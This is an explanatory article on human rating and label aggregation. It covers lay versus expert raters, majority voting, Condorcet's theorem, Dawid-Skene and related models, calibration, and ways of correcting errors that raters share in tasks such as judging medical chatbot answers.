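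*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier work that found the same generosity across 11 languages. The paper's explanation is that people without translation training miss the subtle differences that make one translation better than another. It also notes that many evaluations use amateurs who have rated their own language skills.

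Raters who can't see a difference in quality will report that there is none, and this has affected claims about AI progress. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim that machine translation of Chinese news had reached human quality. The claim rested on ratings by "bilingual crowd workers", whose expertise the original researchers did not describe. Freitag and colleagues confirm that professional translators could still tell the difference between machine and human translations.

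The first condition therefore needs a stricter reading, because raters may need training to notice evidence even when it is on the screen.

### Do non-experts confuse the same animals?

In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues had 20 people identify 15 kinds of animal, including lookalikes such as jaguars, leopards and cheetahs, in about 10,500 photos. The raters were student assistants, not crowd workers, and saw an example photo of each animal before they began. Some also got a tutorial on one group of animals. The correct answers came from iNaturalist, a website where several users had confirmed each identification.

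A single rating was right 67.3% of the time, and a majority vote of about five ratings was right 80.7%. Most mistakes were between animals that look alike. Raters confused one big cat with another or one squirrel with another, but seldom a cat with a squirrel.

The improvement from voting gives a rough idea of how much error the raters shared. Suppose every rater had a 67.3% chance of being right on every photo, and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other animals in the group. The majority would then be right about 88% of the time. If all the wrong answers went to the same lookalike, it would be right only about 80% of the time. The real figure is close to 80%, so voting helped less than it would have if errors had been independent and evenly spread. Raters may have favoured the same wrong animal, or some photos may have been hard for everyone, but it's impossible to tell these explanations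 apart from the totals alone.

The raters did not all make the same mistakes, however. One was very good at telling insects apart but struggled with squirrels, while another often confused the insects. Because the raters had different gaps in their knowledge, their errors partly cancelled out, which is why voting helped as much as it did. Voting may help less with medical answers. Most people have seen some wildlife, but hardly any layperson knows how to treat subcutaneous emphysema, so a group of lay raters may not include even an informed minority.

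Raters who scored higher on a short wildlife quiz tended to identify animals more accurately, which supports testing people on the subject instead of asking about their credentials. But the quiz predicted accuracy only roughly, as two raters who got none of its questions right still identified more than 70% of the animals. Herde and colleagues also found that raters were overconfident when they were most certain.

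### When experts disagree

All of these comparisons treat experts as the standard, and experts often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. Most answers had two graders, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Agreement beyond chance was therefore only about 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354).

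That is low, but most of the criteria involved judgements of what a good answer should do, such as when to ask for more information, so it doesn't mean that physicians disagree this often about medical facts. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good answers and split on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the case left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Adding context should therefore help, but probably not much, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

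Disagreement among experts is a reason to hire several experts rather than a crowd. Physicians differed little in overall leniency, with the grader's identity explaining only 2.4% of the variance in the judgements. If their remaining errors are mostly random, a few physicians can correct each other. Laypeople can't do this when they all find the same wrong answer convincing.

Experts can share errors too. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying the same biases. Agreement among three physicians from one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than the same agreement among three physicians trained in different places.

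A more serious objection is that some expert judgements may rest on no stable standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who rated business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When experts rated some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few scores.

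The experts also had trouble explaining their standards. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert. Adding the expert's own written criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. A labelling prompt can't convey a criterion that experts can't put into words. The evidence is indirect, because the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals and the model was fairly small. But it fits the empathy results, where experts agreed on distinctions that the questions did not spell out.

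Researchers studying hate speech have to decide who counts as an expert. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) used feminist and anti-racism activists as experts and compared their labels on 6,909 tweets with those of untrained crowd workers. The crowd's majority vote marked about 26% of the tweets as racist, sexist or both, and the activists marked about 15%. Agreement between the majority vote and the activists was only 0.34 (kappa), but it rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowd was unanimous.

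The activists had studied hate speech and dealt with it in practice, but they also had political commitments, and another informed group had drawn the line elsewhere. Waseem and a colleague had labelled 2,876 of the same tweets for an earlier dataset, and those labels agreed with the new ones at an average kappa of only 0.14. Most of the disagreements were over tweets labelled as hate speech in the earlier dataset but not in the new one. Kappa is unstable here because almost all of the shared tweets were labelled harmless in the earlier dataset, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that experts share a single standard.

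Waseem suggests saving experts' time by having them look mainly at items on which the crowd disagrees. This works if unanimous crowds are usually right, as they were for the German TikTok comments. It would fail for the medical answers. If each lay rater has an 87% chance of accepting a low-accuracy answer, five raters will all accept it about 50% of the time (0.87⁵). With the mix of answers that Shekar and colleagues used, about a third of the unanimously accepted answers would be low-accuracy, and no physician would see them.

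### Choosing the standard

The right standard depends on what the label is supposed to record.

| Construct | Standard to use |
|---|---|
| A fact, such as whether a treatment works | People with the relevant knowledge, checked against outside evidence where possible |
| Professional quality, such as a good translation | Several trained professionals |
| An effect on someone, such as feeling understood | The person affected, or people in a similar position |
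| A contested social judgement, such as what is hateful | A group that the builder chooses openly and can defend |

Kumar and colleagues' data show why the third row differs from the first two. In one dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood, validated or cared for they felt. On six of nine such questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to these recipients' ratings than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. A recipient is a better authority than a communication expert on how a reply would make the recipient feel. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowd workers may both have rated generously, which would make their ratings look more alike than their judgements were.

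A medical answer can therefore need judgments from two groups. Physicians should decide whether the drain or the operation is the right treatment, and patients should say whether they understood the explanation.

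## Combining several ratings into one label

The company has five ratings of each medical answer and needs to combine them into one label. The rule it uses determines how much random error is left in the label. No such rule can remove an error that nearly all the raters share, and some assign high confidence to the resulting wrong label.

### Majority vote and the mean

A majority vote needs a rule for ties if the number of raters is even or if there are more than two possible answers.

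The mean suits numerical scores, but one careless rater can shift it. If five raters score an answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 1, the mean is 3.6, even though four of the five thought the answer was good. The median, or middle score, is 4, and would be the same if the careless rater had clicked 2 or 3. For yes-or-no questions, a builder can keep the share of yes votes as a soft label instead of using only the majority answer.

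Both rules count every rater equally. The builder doesn't need to know anything about the raters, but a careful rater has no more influence than one who clicks at random.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the right one, and that the votes are independent. Independence means that one voter's mistake on an item doesn't make anyone else's mistake on it more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

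P = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
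|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

As the crowd grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if p is above one half and 0% if p is below it.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when raters differ in accuracy, the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially with the number of raters if the good raters sufficiently outweigh the bad ones. If the good raters are right 70% of the time and the others might always be wrong, more than 71% of the crowd must be good to guarantee an average accuracy above one half. A rule that used each rater's known accuracy could work with far fewer good raters, because it could reverse the votes of a rater who was always wrong and make them as useful as those of one who was always right.

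The most troublesome assumption is that raters are equally accurate on every item. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on three quarters of the items and 25% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 70%, for which the table gives 84% with five votes and 92% with eleven. But both five and eleven votes would give about 76%, because voting corrects nearly all the mistakes on the ordinary items and gets nearly all the misleading items wrong.

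Voting can also enlarge a bias that raters share. Singer and colleagues were concerned with attributes such as race and gender, but the same applies to tone. Suppose assertive and cautious answers are equally accurate, but each rater has a 55% chance of accepting an assertive answer and a 45% chance of accepting a cautious one. The gap in acceptance rates is 10 percentage points with single ratings, 19 with a majority vote of five raters and 27 with a majority vote of eleven.

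### How many independent raters a crowd is worth

For numerical scores, there is a simple formula for how much shared error reduces the benefit of extra raters. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error and r the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item. The error of the mean of n ratings has the variance:

Variance of the mean = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If r is 0, this is the familiar σ²/n. If r is 1, it remains σ² however many raters there are. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of raters, which is the number of independent raters whose mean would be equally precise:

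Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, independent raters. As the number of raters n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.2 it never exceeds five.

| Correlation between errors | 5 raters | 10 raters | 25 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

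In terms of the variances used earlier, r is S / (S + E), the fraction of the total error variance that comes from shared error. Raters who responded equally to accuracy and polish had an r of 0.5, so averaging five of them reduced error variance less than averaging two independent raters would.

Reducing r, the correlation between raters' errors, can be more useful than adding raters. If r falls from 0.2 to 0.1, ten raters are worth 5.3 independent ones, whereas at 0.2 no number of raters is worth more than 5. Shuffling the items and varying the layout between raters may lower r. Measuring r requires gold labels, because raters' scores also correlate when the raters are right.

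### Ten votes on a deepfake

Deepfake videos are a good test of voting because some fakes fool most people. For *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) hired American workers on Prolific to judge whether videos were genuine. They took 48 videos from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge. Each group of 48 had 12 genuine videos, 12 with altered sound, 12 with altered pictures and 12 with both. Ten workers judged each video. Each worker saw only four videos because longer assignments in a pilot had led workers to miss more fakes.

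The researchers counted a five-to-five tie as a vote for "genuine". The table's "correct overall" figures for single judgments follow from the researchers' published error rates.

| | AV-Deepfake1M | Trusted Media Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of video | 7 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Fakes missed, single judgments | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Fakes missed, majority of ten | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Genuine videos flagged, single judgments | 22.5% | 22.5% |
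| Genuine videos flagged, majority of ten | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Correct overall, single judgments | 53.3% | 66.9% |
| Correct overall, majority of ten | 43.8% | 64.6% |

Voting reduced false alarms, though 8.3% is one of the 12 genuine videos. It also increased the share of fakes that were missed in both collections, which lowered overall accuracy because three quarters of the videos were fake. In a collection with few fakes, the same voting would have raised accuracy.

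The AV-Deepfake1M result is close to what Condorcet's formula predicts for raters who are usually wrong. Individual judgments of fakes were correct 45.3% of the time. If every fake had been equally hard to spot and the votes had been independent, the majority would have missed 73% of them. The tie rule probably accounts for a large part of the increase in misses from individual judgments to majority votes. Under the same assumptions, about 24% of the fakes would end in a tie, and settling ties with a coin toss would lower the predicted share of misses to 61%.

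In the Trusted Media Challenge, single judgments caught 63.3% of fakes and missed 36.7%. By the formula, majority voting should have cut the share missed to about 29%, but the majority missed 44.4%, largely because some fakes were much harder to spot than others. Workers missed 28.3% of the fakes with altered sound and 23.3% of those with altered pictures, but 58.3% of those with both. An average detection rate above one half can hide a group of items that most raters get wrong, and aggregation, as Soprano and colleagues write, "cannot recover manipulations that most workers consistently miss".

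The instructions did not remind workers to turn their sound on before the first video, so some may have missed fakes because they watched it muted. A reminder could fix this, but ten more workers with muted sound would miss the same fakes.

The researchers also tried a rule called Dempster–Shafer, which gives more weight to workers who seem reliable on their other videos. The weights were based on only three other videos per worker, which is very little evidence of reliability. The rule missed fewer fakes than the majority vote (63.9% and 33.3%) but flagged more genuine videos (25.0% and 16.7%). Its overall accuracy was slightly higher in both collections, but neither difference was statistically significant.

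### Estimating the labels and the raters together

Raters can be weighted by accuracy even when there are no gold labels to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate accuracy without them. They were studying errors in patient records for which nobody knew the true answer. Their method is still the standard alternative to voting.

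The Dawid–Skene method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true class. For example, the averages that Shekar and colleagues found for laypeople judging medical answers would give this matrix:

| True class | Rater says "valid" | Rater says "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | 95% | 5% |
| Low accuracy | 87% | 13% |

These raters' objections are more informative than their approvals, which a single accuracy figure would not show. The raters are nearly as likely to vote "valid" on a bad answer as on a good one, but 2.6 times as likely to vote "not valid" on a bad one. Suppose all five raters have this matrix, their votes are independent, and 56% of the answers are highly accurate, as in the study. If four raters accept an answer and one objects, the answer has a 59% chance of belonging to the low-accuracy group. A rule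 that rejected every answer with at least one objection would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 57% for majority vote.

With more than two classes, the matrix also records which mistakes a rater tends to make. In the Trusted Media Challenge, raters marked only the pictures as altered in 72% of the votes that flagged a fake with altered sound, and only the sound in 1%. If the matrix recorded this habit, a vote for "altered pictures" would also count as evidence of altered sound.

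Besides the matrices, the method estimates the class frequencies, meaning the share of all items that belong to each class. It alternates between the labels and the raters:

1. **Start with rough labels.** Use the vote shares, so that an item with two yes votes out of three is 67% likely to be a yes.
2. **Estimate the raters.** Treat these probabilities as fractions of items. If a rater's items add up to 40 yes items, and the rater said yes to 36 of those, the rater recognises a yes 90% of the time. Averaging the probabilities over all the items gives the class frequencies.
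3. **Estimate the labels.** For each item and each class, multiply the class frequency by the probability that each rater would give the answer they gave if the item belonged to that class. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on something unobserved. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure".

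As an example of step 3, suppose rater A is right 90% of the time and raters B and C are right 60% of the time, whichever class is true. A says yes, while B and C say no. If yes and no items are equally common, the calculation is:

- Yes: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- No: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability of yes is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, although the majority said no. When the method next estimates the raters' accuracy, it counts this item as 0.8 of a yes item and 0.2 of a no item, so A's vote counts as 0.8 of a correct answer. The probability also depends on how common each class is. If only one item in ten were a yes, the same three votes would give a probability of 0.31.

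In a yes-or-no task where raters are equally accurate on both classes, the method amounts to a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy p has weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for A and 0.41 for B and C, so A can outvote five raters like B but not six.

### When raters share a misconception

The multiplication in step 3 assumes conditional independence, which means that for items with the same true label, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. For example, if a medical answer is wrong, B's accepting it must not make it more likely that C did. A polished but wrong answer breaks this assumption because the polish makes both raters more likely to accept it.

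Suppose A is a physician, B and C are laypeople, and all three judge the same 100 medical answers. Sixty answers are accurate, and all three raters accept them. Ten are inaccurate and clumsy, and all three reject them. The other 30 are inaccurate but polished, so A rejects them while B and C accept them. The table shows what the Dawid–Skene method would calculate, starting from the vote shares.

| | A accepts accurate answers | B and C reject inaccurate answers | Probability that a polished answer is accurate |
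|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 67% |
| Round 1 | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| Round 2 | 71% | 63% | 91% |
| Round 3 | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Truth | 100% | 25% | 0% |

Each round makes the error worse. Because the polished answers are initially treated as probably accurate, A's correct rejections count as mistakes. A's estimated accuracy falls, so A's objections get less weight in the next round. After a few more rounds, A appears to reject a third of all accurate answers, while B and C appear perfect.

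Majority vote would also have mislabelled the 30 polished answers, but the two-to-one splits would still have shown that someone disagreed. The Dawid–Skene method replaces those splits with near-certainty in the wrong labels. Adding more laypeople with the same misconception would increase that certainty, because the method would treat each person's rating as independent evidence.

The method can therefore overrule the majority on particular items, but it still relies on the majority to identify the good raters. The reason is mathematical. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* that some related models fit the ratings equally well if every label is reversed and every good rater becomes a bad one. They choose between the two solutions by starting from the majority vote, and expect this to fail mainly when more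 than half of the majority labels are wrong. In the example above, only 30% are wrong, and the method keeps most of the labels the right way round but still treats the physician as a bad rater.

### Item difficulty and careless raters

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed GLAD, which estimates a difficulty for each item as well as an ability for each rater. The probability of a correct answer is:

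P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

Easiness is always positive. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 62% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.25. As easiness approaches 0, the probability of a correct answer approaches 50%. In GLAD, a wrong answer from a good rater on a hard item is therefore weak evidence against the rater.

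GLAD cannot represent an item that misleads good raters, because its formula gives any rater with ability above 0 at least a 50% chance of being right. It treats an item that most good raters get wrong as an ordinary item with the opposite label. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying, so the probability of a right answer can fall below 50%. But exam markers already know the right answers, and without them it is also hard to use these models to tell a misleading item from an ordinary one with the opposite label.

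MACE is a 2013 model for detecting careless raters. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true label or ignores the item and answers out of habit. For each rater, it estimates how often they ignore items and which answers they favour when they do. For example, someone who ignores half the items and clicks "yes" on those will say yes to every true yes and to half of the true noes. MACE would therefore give less weight to that person's yes answers and treat their no answers as reliable. It is less useful against honest mistakes, because careful raters who are misled by the same item agree with each other and so appear reliable.

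Burrell and Schoenebeck's *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* checked which of these assumptions hold in practice, using seven collections of yes-or-no ratings with known right answers.

- **Accuracy depends on the class.** The typical worker's accuracy on the two classes differed by 6.5 percentage points for film reviews and by 41 points for bird photos. A single accuracy figure per worker, which much of the theory assumes, was implausible in all seven collections.
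- **Difficulty matters in some tasks.** A Dawid–Skene model fitted three of the collections best. The other four needed item difficulty as well, with separate estimates for each class.
- **Few crowds contain distinct experts.** Only the workers who judged bird photos included a clear group who were much better than the rest. In most of the other collections, the best workers were not much more accurate than a typical one.

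Confusion matrices therefore seem useful, but a method for finding a few experts among the raters may turn up none. For example, a crowd judging medical answers may not include a physician.

### When simple voting is enough

More elaborate methods do best in simulations. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) reports a simulation in which twelve raters labelled 1,500 items. Five were right 85% to 97% of the time, five 58% to 72%, and two 35% to 50%. With three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene labels were six to seven points more accurate than majority labels. The gain fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two worst raters. It rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern that a confusion matrix can capture.

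The better labels also needed fewer votes. The most accurate classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels from three votes per item scored 0.973 out of 1, compared with 0.970 when trained on majority labels from five votes.

Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler weighting rule that had been in commercial use. It raised a rater's weight by 0.1, up to a maximum of 2, whenever the rater agreed with the consensus, and lowered it by 0.1 otherwise. With three votes per item, it did no better than majority vote. Both the best and the mediocre raters agreed with the consensus more often than not, so the typical member of each group ended at the maximum weight. Under the formula above, a rater who is right 91% of the time should have nearly four times the weight of one who is right 65% of the time.

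These simulated conditions favour the Dawid–Skene method. The simulation generated the votes independently, and each rater labelled at least 375 items on average, which is plenty for estimating a confusion matrix. In real data, workers often label fewer items and make the same errors as each other more often.

Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority vote, Dawid–Skene, GLAD, MACE and several item response models on six real collections:

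| Collection | Ratings per item | Items per rater | Average rater's accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 2,603 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 67 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10.0 | 34 | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 137 | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| Small photos, many ratings | 51.4 | 200 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Small photos, few ratings | 3.0 | 201 | 82.1% | 91.2% |

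Item response models gave the best labels in four of the six collections, but they were only slightly better than the next-best method. Models with confusion matrices had a clear advantage on the lookalike animals, where each rater had labelled thousands of photos and raters often confused particular species. The researchers also replaced some raters' labels in that collection with random clicks. All the methods still worked with a few random raters, and the advantage over majority vote grew as the number of random raters rose.

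The sentence task from Snow and colleagues' study shows how far real crowds can be from Condorcet's assumptions. A majority vote of ten independent raters, each right 83.6% of the time on every item, would be right 99% of the time, but the real majority vote was right 89.3% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the gold labels, since even experts disagree on some of these items. The rest probably comes from sentences that confused many workers in the same way.

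For music genres, the majority vote was less accurate than the average rater. This may be because the few people who contributed a large share of the ratings were less accurate than average. They had more influence on the vote, which counts every rating equally, than on the average, which counts every rater equally. A method that estimates each rater's accuracy could correct this.

Majority vote is often good enough when each item has many ratings. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite a 2019 study by Yuan Li, Benjamin Rubinstein and Trevor Cohn, who found that public collections commonly had at least five ratings per item and that, with that many ratings, many leading methods did no better than majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method is worth considering when there are only a few ratings per item, raters differ widely in skill, and each has rated enough items to reveal their habits. Running both methods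 takes almost no extra effort, and the items on which they disagree are good ones to send to an expert, although this will not catch errors that both methods make.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Most of these methods give each label a probability, and a majority vote gives a vote share, which builders often treat as a probability. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, labels with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration matters to a builder who wants to train only on labels above 90%, or to send everything below 70% to a physician.

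In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) checked calibration in 39 collections of human ratings. They grouped labels by stated probability, measured the gap between that probability and the share of labels that were right in each group, and averaged the gaps. Vote shares usually understated the probability that a label was right, while the Dawid–Skene method, GLAD and CrowdFM (a neural network trained on artificial crowds) usually overstated it.

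Both tendencies follow from the arithmetic. Suppose five independent raters are each right 70% of the time on either class, and the two classes are equally common. If they vote four to one, the vote share is 80%, but the probability that the majority is right is 93% (odds of (0.7 / 0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1). With thousands of such raters, the majority would almost always be right, but its vote share would settle near 70%. Singer and colleagues prove more generally that, as a crowd grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the raters' average accuracy approaches 100%.

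A method that assumes raters err independently is overconfident when they share errors. If the same five raters all agree, it calculates odds of 69 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. But if shared errors make their five votes worth only two independent ones, the odds are about 5 to 1 and the probability is 84%.

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The builder chooses the temperature T that best fits a sample of gold labels. With T = 2, a probability of 98% becomes 87.5%. Singer and colleagues also tried averaging a method's probabilities with those from majority vote and Dawid–Skene before scaling them. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

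| Method | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Temperature scaling cut the error of the three statistical models by more than half but reduced that of majority vote only slightly. One likely reason is that when raters are unanimous, their label has 100% of the vote, and temperature scaling leaves it at 100%.

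Temperature scaling changes the confidence assigned to a label, but not which label is chosen. It also applies the same correction to every item, so the probabilities can be right on average but badly wrong for one kind of item. For example, vote shares tend to understate how likely the majority label is to be correct, but a medical answer that five laypeople unanimously accept has a vote share of 100%, and by the earlier estimate about a third of such answers would be low-accuracy.

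## Correcting mistakes that most raters share

When most raters accept the same wrong answer, their ratings alone can't reveal the mistake. The argument has four steps:

1. A builder who has only ratings must ask which label would make those ratings more likely.
2. This works as long as raters vote differently on good and bad answers.
3. Raters who share a misconception vote on some bad answers just as they vote on good ones.
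4. For those answers, the ratings are equally likely whichever label is right, so no calculation can choose between the labels.

Suppose four of five raters accept GPT-3's answer about lung surgery. The answer may be accurate, with 80% of people recognising accurate answers, or it may be wrong but persuasive, with 80% of people believing it. A four-to-one vote has a 41% chance in either case, so it doesn't show whether the answer is accurate. A hundred more ratings would only confirm that about 80% of people accept it. Comparing raters across many items, as the Dawid–Skene method does, shows who disagrees with whom, but deciding who is mistaken requires a further assumption.

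Asking raters how confident they are does not solve the problem either, as Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proved. They imagined ideal raters who weigh their evidence perfectly and know how the votes would split if the answer were yes and if it were no. Their example uses two questions about American state capitals:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
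|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who would vote yes if yes were correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would vote yes if no were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |

A builder would see only the last three rows, which are identical for the two questions. Prelec and colleagues show that for any set of votes and confidence levels, and any answer, there is some set of background beliefs under which that answer is correct and ideal raters would give exactly those votes and confidence levels.

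The builder therefore needs labels from somebody who knows the answers, different raters, or some assumption about what the raters know of each other.

### Expert labels on part of the collection

Snow and colleagues used expert labels to measure each worker's errors and reweight the votes. For a yes-or-no task, they counted how often each worker said yes to gold items whose true label was yes, and how often to those whose true label was no. They then combined the votes on each new item with the same multiplication as the Dawid–Skene method, here in logarithms:

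log-odds of yes = log(P(yes) / P(no)) + the sum over raters of log(P(rating | yes) / P(rating | no))

Suppose a rater has judged 40 gold answers, accepting 18 of the 20 accurate ones and 12 of the 20 inaccurate ones. Snow and colleagues added one to each count of approvals and objections, so that a short record could not produce a probability of zero. The rater's acceptance rates become 19/22 for accurate answers and 13/22 for inaccurate ones. An approval from this rater adds ln(19/13) = 0.38 to the log-odds that an answer is accurate, while an objection adds ln(3/9) = −1.10, so an objection carries almost three times as much weight. If a rater accepts inaccurate answers more often than accurate ones, an approval counts against the answer, so using gold labels to weight votes can overturn even a unanimous vote.

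This correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on putting events in order, across crowds of two to ten workers. A builder with few gold items should expect a smaller gain, because Snow and colleagues estimated the workers' errors from 95% of the items. They used 20-fold cross-validation, testing the result on the other 5% and repeating this for each twentieth of the collection. The gains came partly from giving careless workers less weight, which reduces random error.

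Like the Dawid–Skene method, this method assumes that raters err independently on items with the same true label, so it can't identify which inaccurate answers are persuasive.

A builder can also measure the bias of a whole panel. Suppose physicians check a random 100 of the 10,000 medical answers, with these results:

| | Physicians: accurate | Physicians: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority: accurate | 54 | 32 | 86 |
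| Panel's majority: inaccurate | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The panel accepts 86% of the answers and the physicians 56%, so the panel's bias is 30 points. To find the margin of error, score each answer +1 if only the panel accepts it, −1 if only the physicians do, and 0 if they agree:

- Variance of the scores: (32 + 2) / 100 − 0.30² = 0.25
- Standard error of the bias: √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05
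- 95% margin of error: 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10 points

If the panel accepts 86% of the whole collection, the builder can estimate that 56% of the answers are accurate, give or take 10 points. Halving the margin would take 400 checked answers.

This corrects the total much better than it corrects the individual labels. An answer that the panel accepts has a 63% chance of being accurate (54 of 86), so the builder could train on 0.63 instead of 1. But every accepted answer gets the same 0.63, and the sample doesn't show which unchecked answers are wrong. For rejected answers the estimate is 14%, but it is based on only 14 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 40%.

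The correction also fails on kinds of answer that the physicians did not see. If all 100 answers they saw concern adults, the 63% figure may not hold for answers about doses for infants, where the panel might be wrong much more often. Random sampling does not fully prevent this, because a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the collection has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). If present, it will usually appear only once or twice.

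In 10 of the 14 classes that Burrell and Schoenebeck tested, workers' accuracy varied between items with the same true label by more than chance would explain. To account for this, a builder can have the physicians check a fixed number of answers of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is, but this protects only against differences the builder has thought of.

### Selecting and training raters

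The builder can look for raters who do not share the panel's mistake, rather than correct the panel's ratings. Whether a qualification test finds them depends on its questions. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, a 2021 paper on collecting difficult language questions, describes a five-question test that 60% of 200 workers passed by getting at least three right. If a similar test asked raters to judge, yes or no, whether five medical answers were accurate, someone who clicked at random would pass half the time. If three of the answers were accurate, someone who marked all five as accurate would always pass.

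The screening test needs many persuasive but wrong answers to catch the shared error, and enough accurate ones that raters who habitually reject answers also fail. The typical layperson in Shekar and colleagues' experiment would have almost no chance of passing. A strict test can leave few raters even when the task needs no medical knowledge. *RiskCueBench* (2026) required over 98% agreement with experts on 50 videos, and seven workers made the final pool.

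Harder qualification tests seem to select better workers. In an experiment reported in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020), workers who took a difficult test were more accurate afterwards on both easy and difficult tasks. Workers with Amazon's Masters status did well on the easy task but were less accurate on the difficult one than workers who had passed a test.

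Selecting raters can also produce a panel that agrees closely but is wrong. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers, all with approval rates of at least 99%. The workers read instructions and examples, then judged three summaries on six qualities. Only 26 passed an attention check and made at most one mistake, judged against the researchers' own labels. Twelve of these finished an hour-long task. The total cost was $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

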